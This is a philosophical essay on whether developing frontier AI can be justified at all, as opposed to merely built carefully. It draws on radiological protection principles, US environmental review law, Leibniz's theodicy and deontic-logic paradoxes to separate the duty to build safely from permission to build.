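# Whether Building Frontier AI Can Be Justified at All

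## Two questions: whether to build and how to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, and the training of more capable ones. In 2026 the leading systems are large models that write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of them. Some developers want to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Supporters expect faster science, better medicine and more wealth. Many opponents fear a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

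Most debate about frontier AI is about how to build it, including which companies or countries should lead, what tests a model should pass before release, and how much money should go to safety research. Answering these questions doesn't settle whether anyone should build it at all. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) calls that question logically prior to the problem of aligning AI with human values.

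A conditional justification is a reason to prefer one way of building frontier AI to another, given that somebody builds it. A justification of building is a reason to prefer building to the null option, which is not building. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like praise for the same developer. Suppose a company tests its models for twice as long as its rivals do and spends three times as much on safety research. That is a good reason to want this company at the front if some company must be there, but it does not show that building is better than not building.

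A table with three options makes the gap exact. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing about real AI.

| Option | If careful building does good | If careful building does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not building | 0 | 0 |
| Careful building | +5 | −2 |
| Careless building | −10 | −10 |

Careful building beats careless building in both columns, by 15 points where careful building is worth +5 and by 8 points where it is worth −2. But building beats not building only where careful building is worth +5. A developer who proves that careful building is better than careless building therefore hasn't established which column describes the world. The proof is also consistent with a ranking that the table omits, that of an enthusiast who thinks even careless building is better than not building.

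If careless building were much worse, say −100, the advantage of careful building at −2 would grow from 8 points to 98, but careful building would still be 2 points worse than not building. The case for a careful developer often consists largely of descriptions of how badly others would do the job. These descriptions strengthen the conditional justification, but they don't help justify building itself as long as not building is a real option worth 0.

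The null option's value of zero is a reference point, and it does not imply that a world without more capable AI would be harmless. People would go on dying of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. But the table already includes those cures in the +5 for careful building, so subtracting them from the null option as well would count them twice. The zero also assumes that if one developer does not build, nobody does. If a careless rival would take a careful company's place, the company's decision not to build leads to an outcome worth −10. Careful building at −2 is then the better choice for that company, provided that it would displace the rival and not just join it. People dispute whether the real situation is like that, but either way the null option has no definite value until someone specifies what would happen if the company did not build.

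### What "not building" can mean

A proposal not to build frontier AI has to specify who abstains, from what and for how long. Abstention is unilateral if one developer or state does not build while others remain free to, and coordinated if all developers able to build refrain, by agreement or under law. It may last for a fixed time, until certain conditions hold (such as having a method for checking that a model will obey its operators), or permanently. It may cover all frontier training or only training above a capability threshold, which would let developers keep making models up to some level of skill at, say, designing pathogens or doing AI research without help. With two options for who, three for how long and two for what, there are twelve null options, not counting different places to set the threshold.

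The question of whether to build frontier AI can be about a permanent worldwide ban, a temporary halt, or a single company's decision to stop, and an argument about one of these seldom applies to another. Even if a permanent worldwide ban would sacrifice too much medical progress, a two-year halt might not. And the whole world could be safer without superintelligence even if one company would make nobody safer by closing its laboratory.

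The comparison also depends on how long a developer holds off, because one who waits can still build later. Suppose never building is worth 0, careful building now is worth +5, and careful building after some years of safety research is worth +7, after subtracting losses from the delay. Building now is then better than never building but worse than waiting, so comparing it only with never building is not enough to justify building today. If careful building now were instead worth −2, that would be a reason not to build now, but it would not rule out building later, since research might raise the value above zero.

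*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes the first article of a draft treaty, which shows how hard it is to keep a ban on superintelligence narrow. Under the article, which sets no end date, each party promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent its development within its borders. That promise alone would still allow the training of lesser models. But the drafters do not claim to know at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, and they cite this uncertainty as the reason for a second promise, that the parties will neither engage in nor permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. How much frontier training would remain lawful depends on how officials read "materially". The parties also agree to assist, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures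 against development in states outside the treaty, so the drafters are aiming at coordinated abstention even if some states refuse to sign.

Forecasts also need to be separated from decisions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would destroy humanity. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats that forecast as one part of a broader claim, that a nation should decommission its whole system for frontier AI development now, through an international treaty. Someone could accept the forecast and still favour a smaller null option, such as a ban on training above a threshold, if she believed inspectors could recognise the threshold before anyone crossed it. Someone who doubted this would have a reason to stop earlier.

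Frontier AI already exists, so the null option today is to keep using present models and stop training more capable ones. The zero in the table then stands for a world with the AI it has now, including whatever good and harm that AI continues to do. Withdrawing existing models would be a larger step and would take away something that a great many people use. It may also be impossible where a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because copies sit on private machines.

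Declining to release a finished model is a smaller step than not building one. The developer can still use the model internally and start work on a successor the next day, and a thief can still copy it. A company that withholds a model has not chosen the null option, though it may have good reasons for withholding it.

### Radiological protection: justification before optimisation

Some older fields have faced the same pair of questions and have put them in order. Radiological protection, the discipline that limits harm from X-rays, nuclear plants and other sources of ionising radiation, does so most explicitly. Its leading advisory body is the International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, an independent charity that dates from a 1928 congress of radiologists. In its *Publication 103* (2007) the commission sets out three principles:

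- Justification: any decision that alters people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
- Optimisation of protection: those responsible should keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- Dose limits: the total dose that any one person receives from regulated sources in planned situations, leaving aside the medical treatment of patients, should not exceed a set limit.

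The commission only makes recommendations, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has included all three principles in its Fundamental Safety Principles. Many states base their national rules on the international safety standards that the agency and its partner organisations sponsor.

The ICRP puts justification strictly before both optimisation and dose limits. It intends optimisation for situations "that have been deemed to be justified". ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* reprints a paragraph in which the ICRP applies dose limits to exposures from "practices that are already justified".

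Optimisation aims for the best protection "under the prevailing circumstances", and those circumstances include the practice itself. An engineer who optimises an X-ray room decides how thick the lead should be, where the operator stands and how long the exposure lasts. Having no X-ray machine would give the lowest dose, but that isn't one of her options, and the ICRP explicitly separates optimisation from minimising the dose. A safety team told to make a training run as safe as reasonably achievable is in the same position. The team may do excellent work without ever considering whether the run should take place.

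When decision-makers judge whether an activity is justified, the ICRP wants them to count every consequence, including risks, costs and benefits unrelated to radiation. It requires only that the net benefit be positive, which means that the activity must be better than the null option. It does not require them to find the best alternative, a task it considers beyond the responsibility of radiological protection authorities. In the table above, careful building passes this test at +5 and fails at −2, although at −2 it is still the better of the two ways of building. A project worth +5 passes even if some other project would be worth +9. For frontier AI, the other project might be a set of narrow systems that do the medical research without the general abilities that cause the worry.

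For AI, such a rule would require someone to set out the expected benefits and harms of a large training run before the developer began it, and to show that the balance was positive. The harms would include unemployment, misuse and the chance of catastrophe. The ICRP usually makes governments or national authorities responsible for this judgement, often after public consultation, so the developer would usually not make it. The ICRP tells them to look for an overall benefit to society, not necessarily to each individual, and expects them to reopen the judgement when new information or technology appears.

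The ICRP regards a few practices as unjustified without weighing their benefits and harms, unless the circumstances are exceptional. These include adding radioactive substances to food, drinks, cosmetics, toys or jewellery. People who want to prohibit superintelligence outright are in effect asking for it to be put on a similar list.

The commission's distinction between new and existing radiation sources also fits the difference between building no more models and withdrawing those that exist. Nobody should introduce a new source unless its benefits offset the harm, so the default is to leave it out. Authorities cannot switch off the radon that seeps into houses from the ground. They can only limit how it reaches people, for example by ventilating a cellar, and they must justify that countermeasure, which has drawbacks of its own. A new training run resembles a new source. A model whose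 weights already circulate freely resembles radon, and officials who wanted to suppress it would have to show that the attempt would do more good than harm. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is closer to a new source, since the developer can shut it down and the ICRP applies justification to continuing an activity as well as to starting one.

The comparison has limits. Radiation specialists can measure doses, and by 2007 the commission could report that its estimates of cancer risk had changed little in seventeen years. Frontier AI has no unit of dose, and the worst outcome that people fear from it has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its frequency. An authority that applied the ICRP's test to a training run would have far weaker figures, which is a reason to doubt any confident answer about net benefit, positive or negative. This doesn't justify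 skipping the question and going straight to optimisation, because a safety team that did so would still be assuming that the answer is positive.

### Environmental review: comparison with no action

United States law has a weaker procedure, which requires officials to compare a project with its alternatives and then lets them choose. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, as amended to 2025) requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on any major federal action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment. The statement must cover the action's foreseeable effects, the harms the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead, any irreversible commitment of federal resources, and a "reasonable range of alternatives". The analysis of alternatives must include any negative environmental impacts of not carrying out the project "in the case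 of a no action alternative".

Congress added those words about no action in 2023. Before then, the clause read only "alternatives to the proposed action", as the notes in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* show. The explicit duty to include no action among the alternatives came from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, the body in the President's office that advises on the act. The council removed those regulations by an interim rule in February 2025, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. The comparison with no action now depends on the statute and on whatever procedures each agency adopts.

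The statutory text has a weakness that would matter for AI. Congress asks for feasible alternatives that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", and each environmental document must briefly state that purpose, so the choice of alternatives would depend heavily on who drafted the statement. If an agency gave its purpose as owning the most capable model in the world, not building would fail to meet it by definition. Not building this particular model would remain an alternative if the purpose were to cure more diseases, alongside other ways of paying for medical research.

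The act does not require an agency to choose the best option, even if its comparison is perfect. The Council on Environmental Quality notes that the act "does not mandate particular results", and in May 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, described it as a modest procedural requirement and told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions. An agency could score careful building at −2 and not building at 0 and still build, which it could not justify under the ICRP's principle.

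The act also covers only the actions of federal agencies. A company training a model with its own money on its own land would need no review unless the project involved a federal decision, such as a permit or a grant. If it did, the agency would have two years, with possible extensions, to finish a full environmental impact statement. If the project could not start without the federal decision, the review would impose a temporary abstention. Congress requires the agency to commission new research for the review only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the time and cost are not unreasonable. Research into whether people could keep control of the model would seem essential if the agency accepted loss of control as an effect on the human environment. A data centre's demand for water and electricity would much more easily count as such an effect.

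The Council on Environmental Quality gave the fullest account of what "no action" means in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), guidance it has since withdrawn and keeps on display only as history. The council told agencies to analyse no action even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, because officials need a benchmark for measuring the effects of acting. By that reasoning, even a government convinced that it must build frontier AI would have to describe what would happen if it did not. The council also wanted agencies to include the predictable responses of others. If refusing permission for a railway would lead someone to build a road and send more trucks along it, the analysis of no action should include those trucks. Similarly, an agency deciding whether to fund a training run would have to consider whether a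 rival would train a similar model anyway, and would need grounds for predicting that the rival would.

The Council on Environmental Quality also recognised that "no action" has two senses. When an agency is deciding on a single project, it means that the project does not take place. When the agency is revising a plan for an existing programme, such as the management of a forest, it means carrying on as before, and the council thought that imagining no management at all would be a "useless academic exercise". Both senses apply to frontier AI. No action on a proposed training run means not doing the run. But the industry as a whole trains larger models every year, so for it no action means continuing to build, and a halt is a change that somebody has to propose and defend.

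## Leibniz on why God created a world rather than none

When the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) defended God's creation of the world, he faced the problem that knowing the best way to make something does not give a reason to make it at all. His *Theodicy*, a title he coined from the Greek words for God and justice, first appeared anonymously in Amsterdam in 1710. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, the book grew out of conversations at the Prussian court about the writer Pierre Bayle, whose objections to God's justice Leibniz wanted to refute.

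In the book, Leibniz tries to explain how a God with unlimited power, knowledge and goodness can deserve praise for a world full of suffering and sin. He defends God against the charges of being the author of sin and of failing to do better. His famous answer to the second charge is that God chose the best of all possible worlds. Taken alone, that answer justifies God's choice only if he was going to create some world, and Leibniz knew that God could also have created nothing.

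### The objection that the world need not exist

An appendix to the *Theodicy* restates the controversy as a series of formal arguments with replies. Leibniz, in *This is the best of all possible worlds*, an excerpt from that appendix, begins with an objector who reasons that anyone who fails to choose the best course lacks power, knowledge or goodness, and that God failed to choose it in creating this world. Leibniz denies that God failed, so the objector offers a supporting argument:

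- Suppose someone makes a thing that contains evil, although he could have made it without evil or it "need not have been made at all". Then he does not choose the best course.
- God made such a world.
- Therefore God did not choose the best course.

Leibniz accepts the premise about God. He agrees that the world contains evil and that God could have made a world without evil, or no world at all, because creation depended on God's free will. But he rejects the general rule in the first premise.

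Scaramal argues in *Niilismo metafísico e incompossibilidade em Leibniz* (2024) that Leibniz sincerely accepted the possibility of no world, rather than admitting it only to humour the objector. Leibniz introduces the admission with the words "one must confess" and gives his own reason for it, God's free will. He also held throughout his career that God can annihilate any created thing by a miracle. Scaramal reasons that if God could annihilate every creature, he could equally have created none.

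Leibniz answers the general rule by arguing that the best course does not always avoid evil, because a greater good may come with the evil. An army general, for example, will prefer a great victory with a slight wound to no wound and no victory. Leibniz adds that an imperfection in a part may be necessary for the perfection of the whole, and he recalls the old Christian idea that Adam's fall was a fortunate sin because it led to the incarnation of Christ. He thinks that showing that a world with evil may be better than one without it is enough to refute the objection. He then claims to have shown in the book that this universe must be "better than every other possible universe".

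The objector said God could have avoided evil by making a flawless world or by making no world. Leibniz's summing-up mentions only the flawless world, but his example of a general who accepts a wound to win a victory also addresses the second option. A general who keeps his army in camp has neither the wound nor the victory. If the victory is worth 10 and the wound is worth -1, fighting is worth 9 and staying in camp is worth 0. The general is therefore an exception to the rule that nobody should make a flawed thing that he could have left unmade. Because the rule allows no exceptions, one is enough to defeat it, so Leibniz's reply answers both parts of the objection.

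It doesn't follow that creating this world was better than creating none. If the wound is worth −12, the general should stay in camp, and Leibniz's example doesn't show how large the world's evils are compared with its goods. His stronger claim doesn't show this either, because it compares universes only with other universes. Suppose the possible worlds were worth −6, −3 and −1. The world worth −1 would be better than every other possible universe but worse than no universe, just as careful building at −2 was in the three-option table.

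Scaramal thinks it would be forced for Leibniz to count the absence of creation as an empty possible world that ranks below the best one. In Leibniz's philosophy, a world is a collection of creatures and God stands outside it, so if God creates nothing, there is no world to rank. Leibniz therefore needs a separate premise, that the best world is better than none.

The general also differs from God in that he is already at war. His enemy exists whether or not he fights, so going without a victory leaves him worse off. Before creation, nobody was under threat or waiting for the good that a world might bring, so it is unclear what would count as God's victory.

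### What a world adds

Leibniz's answer lies in his account of perfection. As Rutherford, in *The Actual World*, explains, Leibniz defines perfection as the "magnitude of positive reality". Positive reality is what a thing is, as opposed to its limits, so that a mind that understands much has more of it than a mind that understands little. A world's perfection also depends on variety and order, and the most perfect world has the greatest variety of things under the greatest order. Leibniz thinks that God's goodness aims at "communicating himself", which Rutherford takes to mean that the production of perfection is one of God's ends. The missing premise can then be reconstructed in five steps:

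1. The perfection of created things is the amount of positive reality in them.
2. If God creates nothing, that amount is zero.
3. Every possible world contains some positive reality, and the best world contains the most.
4. God's goodness gives him a reason to create things in proportion to their perfection.
5. God therefore has a reason to prefer the best world to none.

Leibniz thinks the existence of a world needs explaining because nothingness is "simpler and easier than something". Neither quality gives God much reason to create nothing. Ease can hardly matter to a being of unlimited power, and simplicity alone would be a weak reason to forgo all created perfection. Rutherford reads Leibniz as holding that there could have been no world, though a God who understood what was good would never choose that.

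In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz describes a struggle in God's mind among all the possible things, each claiming existence, which the most perfect combination wins. He says that the struggle begins "as soon as God has decreed to create something". Taken literally, then, it explains which world God creates but not why he decides to create one. Rutherford points out that the struggle is a metaphor, because things that don't exist cannot strive. A possible thing's "claim" is only the strength of God's reason to create it. On that reading, the reasons do bear on the decree, since they hold whether or not God has already decided to create, and step 4 provides the explanation for the decree that the struggle alone could not.

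Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different scale, which sorts worlds into bad, neutral and good ones. He argues that if there were a best world within God's power, God would not be free to create another world or to create none. Rowe assumes that the best world is the highest in a series of good ones, so a God who created nothing would bring about less good than he could. He adds that we would then have no basis for thanking God for the world, because his nature would have required him to create it.

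Leibniz ranks worlds by their positive reality, so having no world ranks last and every world is better than none, however miserable its inhabitants. Rowe's scale counts unhappiness as bad in itself. On that scale, the absence of a world is naturally worth zero, below the good worlds and above the bad ones, so even the best available world could be worse than none. Whether the best world must be better than nothing depends largely on which scale is right.

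Leibniz has a defence of his scale. He counts suffering and sin as evils but traces both to the limits of creatures, and he treats a limit as a lack of reality rather than a negative amount of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as holding that good has no upper bound, while evil has a lower bound at nonexistence. If that is right, no amount of evil can make a world worse than nothing. In his twenties, however, Leibniz had ridiculed the related doctrine that sin is a mere lack, comparing its defenders to someone who takes credit for two strokes of a violin bow but not for the resulting discord. The comparison is a problem for his mature view too. An agonising pain seems as real as a pleasure, and a creature whose life is mostly agony may have plenty of positive reality and still be worse off for existing.

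The appendix also contains a reply that does not depend on this theory of evil. To the objection that there is more evil than good in intelligent creatures, Leibniz answers that the happiness of the blessed may exceed the misery of the damned, even if the damned are more numerous. He adds that creatures without reason are incomparably more numerous than those with it, so the good in them may outweigh any surplus of evil in rational creatures. These arguments address whether the world contains more good than evil overall, which is what a comparison with nothing requires. But Leibniz mostly offers possibilities, which he says are enough to answer an objection. They do answer someone who claims that the total must be negative, but they do not show that creation was better than no creation. To show that, he has to fall back on God's perfection and argue that such a being would not have created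 a world unless it was worth creating.

### If no world is the best

Leibniz describes a very different route to the null option in section 8 of the *Theodicy*, a passage included in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*. If there were no best among the possible worlds, he writes, God "would not have produced any". If the possible worlds were worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, each would be good and better than nothing, yet Leibniz's God would create none of them. Whichever he picked, a better one would be available, so he would have no sufficient reason to stop there. In section 196 Leibniz compares this to deciding to make a sphere with no reason for making it any particular size. In a letter to the Jesuit Bartholomew Des Bosses, which Rutherford quotes, he repeats that without a best series of things God would have created nothing, because God cannot act without a reason or prefer the less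 perfect to the more perfect.

In the case Leibniz considers in section 8, God creates nothing only because he has no reason to choose one world over the others. The worlds may all be splendid, whereas the usual argument against creating something is that the results would be bad.

Leibniz doesn't believe that God ever had to choose among worlds with no best one. He infers from the existence of a world that there is a best one. He concedes that any single creature can be surpassed, but denies that this is true of the universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future eternity. Many philosophers doubt that there is a best world. Thomas Aquinas thought that God could make a better world than any he made, and Rowe reports Thomas Morris's argument that adding one more good thing to a world with any number of them seems to make it better. Lloyd Strickland (2005), in *On The Necessity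 Of The Best (Possible) World*, agrees with Leibniz and calls the denial of a best world mistaken, but he gives his reasons elsewhere and asks readers to grant him the point.

The more serious problem is whether creating nothing would be reasonable if there were no best world. Robert Adams notes in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972) that God could not avoid a second-rate choice by creating nothing, because having no world would surely be less excellent than having some of the worlds open to him. Grover (2003) makes the same objection in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*. It is especially awkward for Leibniz because his scale of perfection ranks nothingness last. His God would reject every good world because a better one was possible, and then choose nothingness, which is worse than all of them.

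A defender of Leibniz could answer that creating nothing is at least not arbitrary. Any particular size for the sphere would need a reason, whereas making no sphere involves no choice of size. Leibniz seems to mean something like this when he says that in mathematics, when there is no maximum or minimum and nothing stands out, nothing may be done at all. I don't think this answer is enough, because creating nothing does stand out, as the worst of the options.

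Steinberg goes further than Adams and Grover. In *Leibniz, creation and the best of all possible worlds* (2007), he defends Leibniz's claim that God would create only the best, and then argues that if no world were best, God could not refrain from creating without contradiction. Together, these claims imply that God could neither create nor refrain from creating in that case. Steinberg concludes that either this is the best possible world or God is not our creator.

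James Petrik drew a milder conclusion from a similar contradiction. He suggested that if the same reasoning implies both that God must not create and that he must not refrain from creating, we cannot rely on it. Grover (2004), in *Rival creator arguments and the best of all possible worlds*, replies that contradictory results are a good guide if the reasoning is sound, because we must then give up one of the assumptions. We can accept that this is the best world, or give up the assumption that God is perfect. Rowe answers the objection in the same way, and concludes that if for every world there is a better one, no perfect creator exists.

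Another way out is to drop the requirement that God create the best world. Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder imagine Jove, an all-powerful, all-knowing being who faces an endless series of ever better worlds. He discards the unacceptable ones, numbers the rest upwards from the worst, and uses a randomising device to choose world 777. Jove could have done better, but the Howard-Snyders see no moral defect in him, and if he had accepted only the best, he would have created nothing. Rowe objects that a being with a higher standard, who refused any world below 801 while better ones were available, would be morally better than Jove. Grover doubts that a device can be random for someone who knows in advance what it will pick. Both objections concern perfect goodness, and neither gives a reason to create nothing, since even a merely decent creator who picked any of the good worlds would have done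 better than one who picked none.

Strickland examines an argument that God would have to create nothing even if there were a best world. If God decides to create, his nature requires him to create the best possible world. Then no other world is really possible, and a world cannot be the best possible one if there are no other possible worlds to compare it with. God would have to create something impossible, so a perfect God would have to create nothing, but a world does exist. Strickland avoids this conclusion by comparing our world with others that are free of contradiction in themselves but that God would never make. Our world is then the best world, though not the best possible one. His first premise, like the principle that Adams attacks, is conditional: if God creates, he creates the best. Kant praised a necessity from which there can be "nothing but the best", and Strickland remarks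 that Kant should have written "nothing or the best".

### God alone, and whether creation wrongs anyone

Some of the difficulty comes from leaving out God's own goodness when comparing a world with no world. A believer might argue that God is infinitely perfect, so God existing alone is already the best possible state of affairs. Finite creatures would add nothing to its value, and their sins might reduce it. God would then have no reason to create even the best world.

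Strickland excludes God from the value of a world because a creator deciding what to make considers the goodness of what he makes, not the goodness of himself and his creation together. This reasoning has some force. God exists whether or not he creates, so if values simply add up, his own goodness appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. But infinite amounts do not subtract in the ordinary way, and the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, a principle Rowe accepts. A believer who applied that principle could hold that God with a flawed creation is worse than God alone, or that a generous God with creatures to love is better. Leibniz favors the second view when he says that one aim of God's goodness is for God to communicate himself, but this phrase gives no argument against the view that a perfect being has no need to do so.

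Adams asks whether a creator who makes less than the best wrongs anybody. He argues that creatures God never makes cannot complain, because someone who never exists has no rights and suffers no unkindness. By the same reasoning, a God who created nothing would wrong nobody. Suppose that none of the creatures God does make would have existed in the best world, and that each has a life worth living. A creature that complained that God had not made the best world would be asking never to have existed. The same reply would work against a creature that complained that God had created anything at all.

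Adams therefore finds no duty to create the best. He explains God's choice by grace, which he defines as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. In one of his examples, parents could take a drug to have a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. He does not think they would do wrong by having an ordinary child instead. Grover replies that Adams has confused the best creatures with the best world. Leibniz denied that there is a best creature, and his God judges worlds as wholes.

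Grover also doubts that every life in our world is worth living. Some people live short lives so full of pain that existence seems only a burden to them, unless a life after death makes up for it. Adams does not claim that creating such a person must be wrong, but his reason for thinking it isn't no longer applies. Creating no world avoids this risk, and the same consideration matters for anyone who might create artificial minds that suffer.

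### Human builders

People deciding whether to build frontier AI face a choice with the same structure, and they need the same kind of extra premise, about what building adds. A developer can also give the general's reply that great benefits may come with some harm. This fairly answers a critic who thinks any risk of harm rules out building, but it shows only that building might be worthwhile, which isn't enough to justify a training run.

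The case for building frontier AI also depends on what is counted as good. In section 119 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz denies that God's gift of reason has done human beings more harm than good, but says that even if it had, giving it might still have suited the perfection of the universe, since the happiness of rational creatures is only one of God's aims. A builder who similarly valued intelligence or complexity apart from human happiness could approve of a future in which machines flourished and people did not. Most people who hope for cures and wealth from AI are counting benefits to people, and by that measure AI can do more harm than good.

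The puzzle about endlessly better worlds resembles one about how long to wait before building AI. If every further year of safety research made a powerful system a little better to build, a developer who insisted on the best possible moment would never build, even if building in any of those years would have been better than never building. In practice, delay has drawbacks, and at some point further research may no longer justify them, so there may well be a best time to build. Until someone has reason to think that time has arrived, the puzzle doesn't support building now.

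Leibniz's verdict in favour of creating depends on facts about God that are not true of any developer. God knows the value of every world before he chooses. Leibniz admits that he cannot compare infinite worlds in detail, so he infers that this world is the best from the fact that God chose it. But a developer's decision to train a model does not prove that training it was better than not training it. As Adams reads him, Leibniz thinks people should follow general moral rules because they do not know many of the consequences of their actions, and that only an all-knowing God should judge each act by its results. Leibniz also agrees with St Paul that people may not do evil so that good may come, but he allows God to permit sins for the sake of a greater good.

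God also has no competitors. The rival creators in Grover's discussion are imaginary, and in Leibniz's system no world can exist unless God wills it. Creating nothing therefore has a definite value, because there is no world if God refrains, whereas the outcome of one AI developer refraining depends on what the others do.

Finally, when God decides whether to create a world, nobody else exists to be put at risk, so Adams can limit his question to whether God wrongs the creatures he makes. A developer decides in a world of some eight billion people, who could lose their lives or their control over the future if the decision is bad. Those people could still have a complaint even if every mind the developer created had a life worth living.

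## Why a duty to build safely does not make building permissible

Supporters and opponents of building frontier AI can agree that a company that builds it ought to build it carefully. But it doesn't follow that a company that builds it carefully is doing nothing wrong. Deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic that deals with obligation and permission, shows why.

A conditional duty has the form "if you do A, you ought to do B." On the standard reading, which Pummer (2019) explains in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, this is true when B is the morally best of the options compatible with A. Logicians write it as O(B | A) and call the operator O dyadic because it links a condition and a duty. For an unconditional duty, O(B), B must be the best of all the options.

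Under the condition "if you build", we compare only the two ways of building in the three-option table. Careful building, at +5 or −2, is better than careless building, at −10, so "if you build, you ought to build carefully" is true in both columns. For an unconditional duty to build carefully, we must also consider not building, at 0, which is better than careful building in the column where careful building is at −2. The conditional duty is true in that column even though building is not the best option, so we cannot validly infer from the duty that building is best.

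On the table's numbers, anyone who accepts "if you build, build carefully" should also accept "if you won't build carefully, don't build". A company that won't build carefully can only choose between not building, which scores 0, and building carelessly, which scores −10.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The dyadic operator may look like needless machinery. Why not take the ordinary "ought" and combine it with the ordinary "if"? Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this fails. His target was the system that logicians now call standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. The system has only plain duties, and three of its principles matter here:

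- If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- If p ought to be, then it is not the case that not-p ought to be. Duties never conflict.
- Whatever logic alone can prove ought to be.

Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help.

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
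3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four sentences could easily be true together. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once someone has broken another duty. But sentences 1 and 2 imply, by the first principle, that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Since the system allows no conflicts of duty, the four sentences contradict each other within it.

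One could rewrite sentence 3 to match sentence 2, as "It ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them." This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from sentence 1 alone, so it adds nothing. The same problem arises with AI safety. Suppose a company ought not to build. In standard deontic logic, it follows that it ought to be that, if the company builds, it builds carefully. It also follows that it ought to be that, if the company builds, it builds carelessly, because both "if" sentences are true of a company that never builds. Rewritten this way, a duty to build safely doesn't favor careful building over careless building, so it is no use for limiting the damage.

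Dropping the ban on conflicting duties doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the puzzle would still imply that Jones faces a moral dilemma, and he doesn't seem to face one. In the usual systems, a single dilemma also makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. Almost all deontic logicians now agree that Chisholm was right, and that a plain "ought" combined with the "if" of elementary logic cannot express a contrary-to-duty obligation.

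### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's puzzle of 1984 is closer to the argument about AI, because it ends with a duty to do the forbidden thing. Hector-Neri Castañeda called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic, according to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. It runs as follows:

1. John Doe ought not to kill his mother.
2. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently.
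3. Doe kills his mother.
4. So he ought to kill her gently (from 2 and 3).
5. Nobody can kill someone gently without killing her.
6. So Doe ought to kill his mother (from 4 and 5).

The last step uses the inheritance rule, by which, if doing one thing logically entails doing another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. The rule follows from the principles of standard deontic logic. Logic alone can prove that if Doe kills gently, he kills, so it ought to be the case that if he kills gently, he kills. By the first principle, it then follows that if Doe ought to kill gently, he ought to kill. The rule usually looks harmless. For example, if Jones ought to bring his neighbours hot soup, he ought to bring them soup.

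The corresponding argument about AI replaces killing with building. A company ought not to build, but if it builds, it ought to build carefully. It does build, so it ought to build carefully. Nobody can build carefully without building, so it ought to build. The argument would persuade nobody in this form, but the mistake is easier to miss when someone praises a company for meeting its duty to build safely and then treats the building itself as part of that duty.

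One way to block the argument is to give up the inheritance rule, so that a duty to kill gently does not imply a duty to kill. The other is to deny step 4, as the dyadic reading does. On that reading, O(gently | kill) means that killing gently is the best way to kill. Doe's going to kill does not give him an unconditional duty to kill gently, because sparing his mother is still his best option. Joaquin answers instead that the paradox is ill-formulated. Logicians disagree about the repair, but they are looking for one because a duty to kill is absurd.

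*Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986) presents the puzzle in terms of a legal system that forbids Smith to murder Jones and also requires that, if Smith murders Jones, he murder him gently. A legislature that passed both rules would not have made gentle murder lawful. Similarly, a statute that requires companies to test their frontier models does not settle whether they should be training them. A detailed safety code does not contain official approval of the training, though people may well take it as a sign of approval.

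Blocking step 4 completely has a drawback. Once Doe has made up his mind, it seems that he really ought to be gentle, and a logic that never lets anyone reach that conclusion gives no guidance when guidance is urgent. Carmo and Jones (this Jones is a logician) proposed a compromise in 2002, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in detail. In their system, a conditional duty O(B | A) yields an actual duty to do B only under two conditions:

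- A is fixed, given what the people involved have decided.
- Both doing B and not doing B are still possible.

If Doe is set on killing, he can still do it gently or brutally, so he has an actual duty to do it gently. The rule gives him no actual duty to kill, because his decision has ruled out the alternative. Carmo and Jones also recognise ideal duties, which depend on what would be possible if people decided differently. Doe therefore still has an ideal duty not to kill, which he violates.

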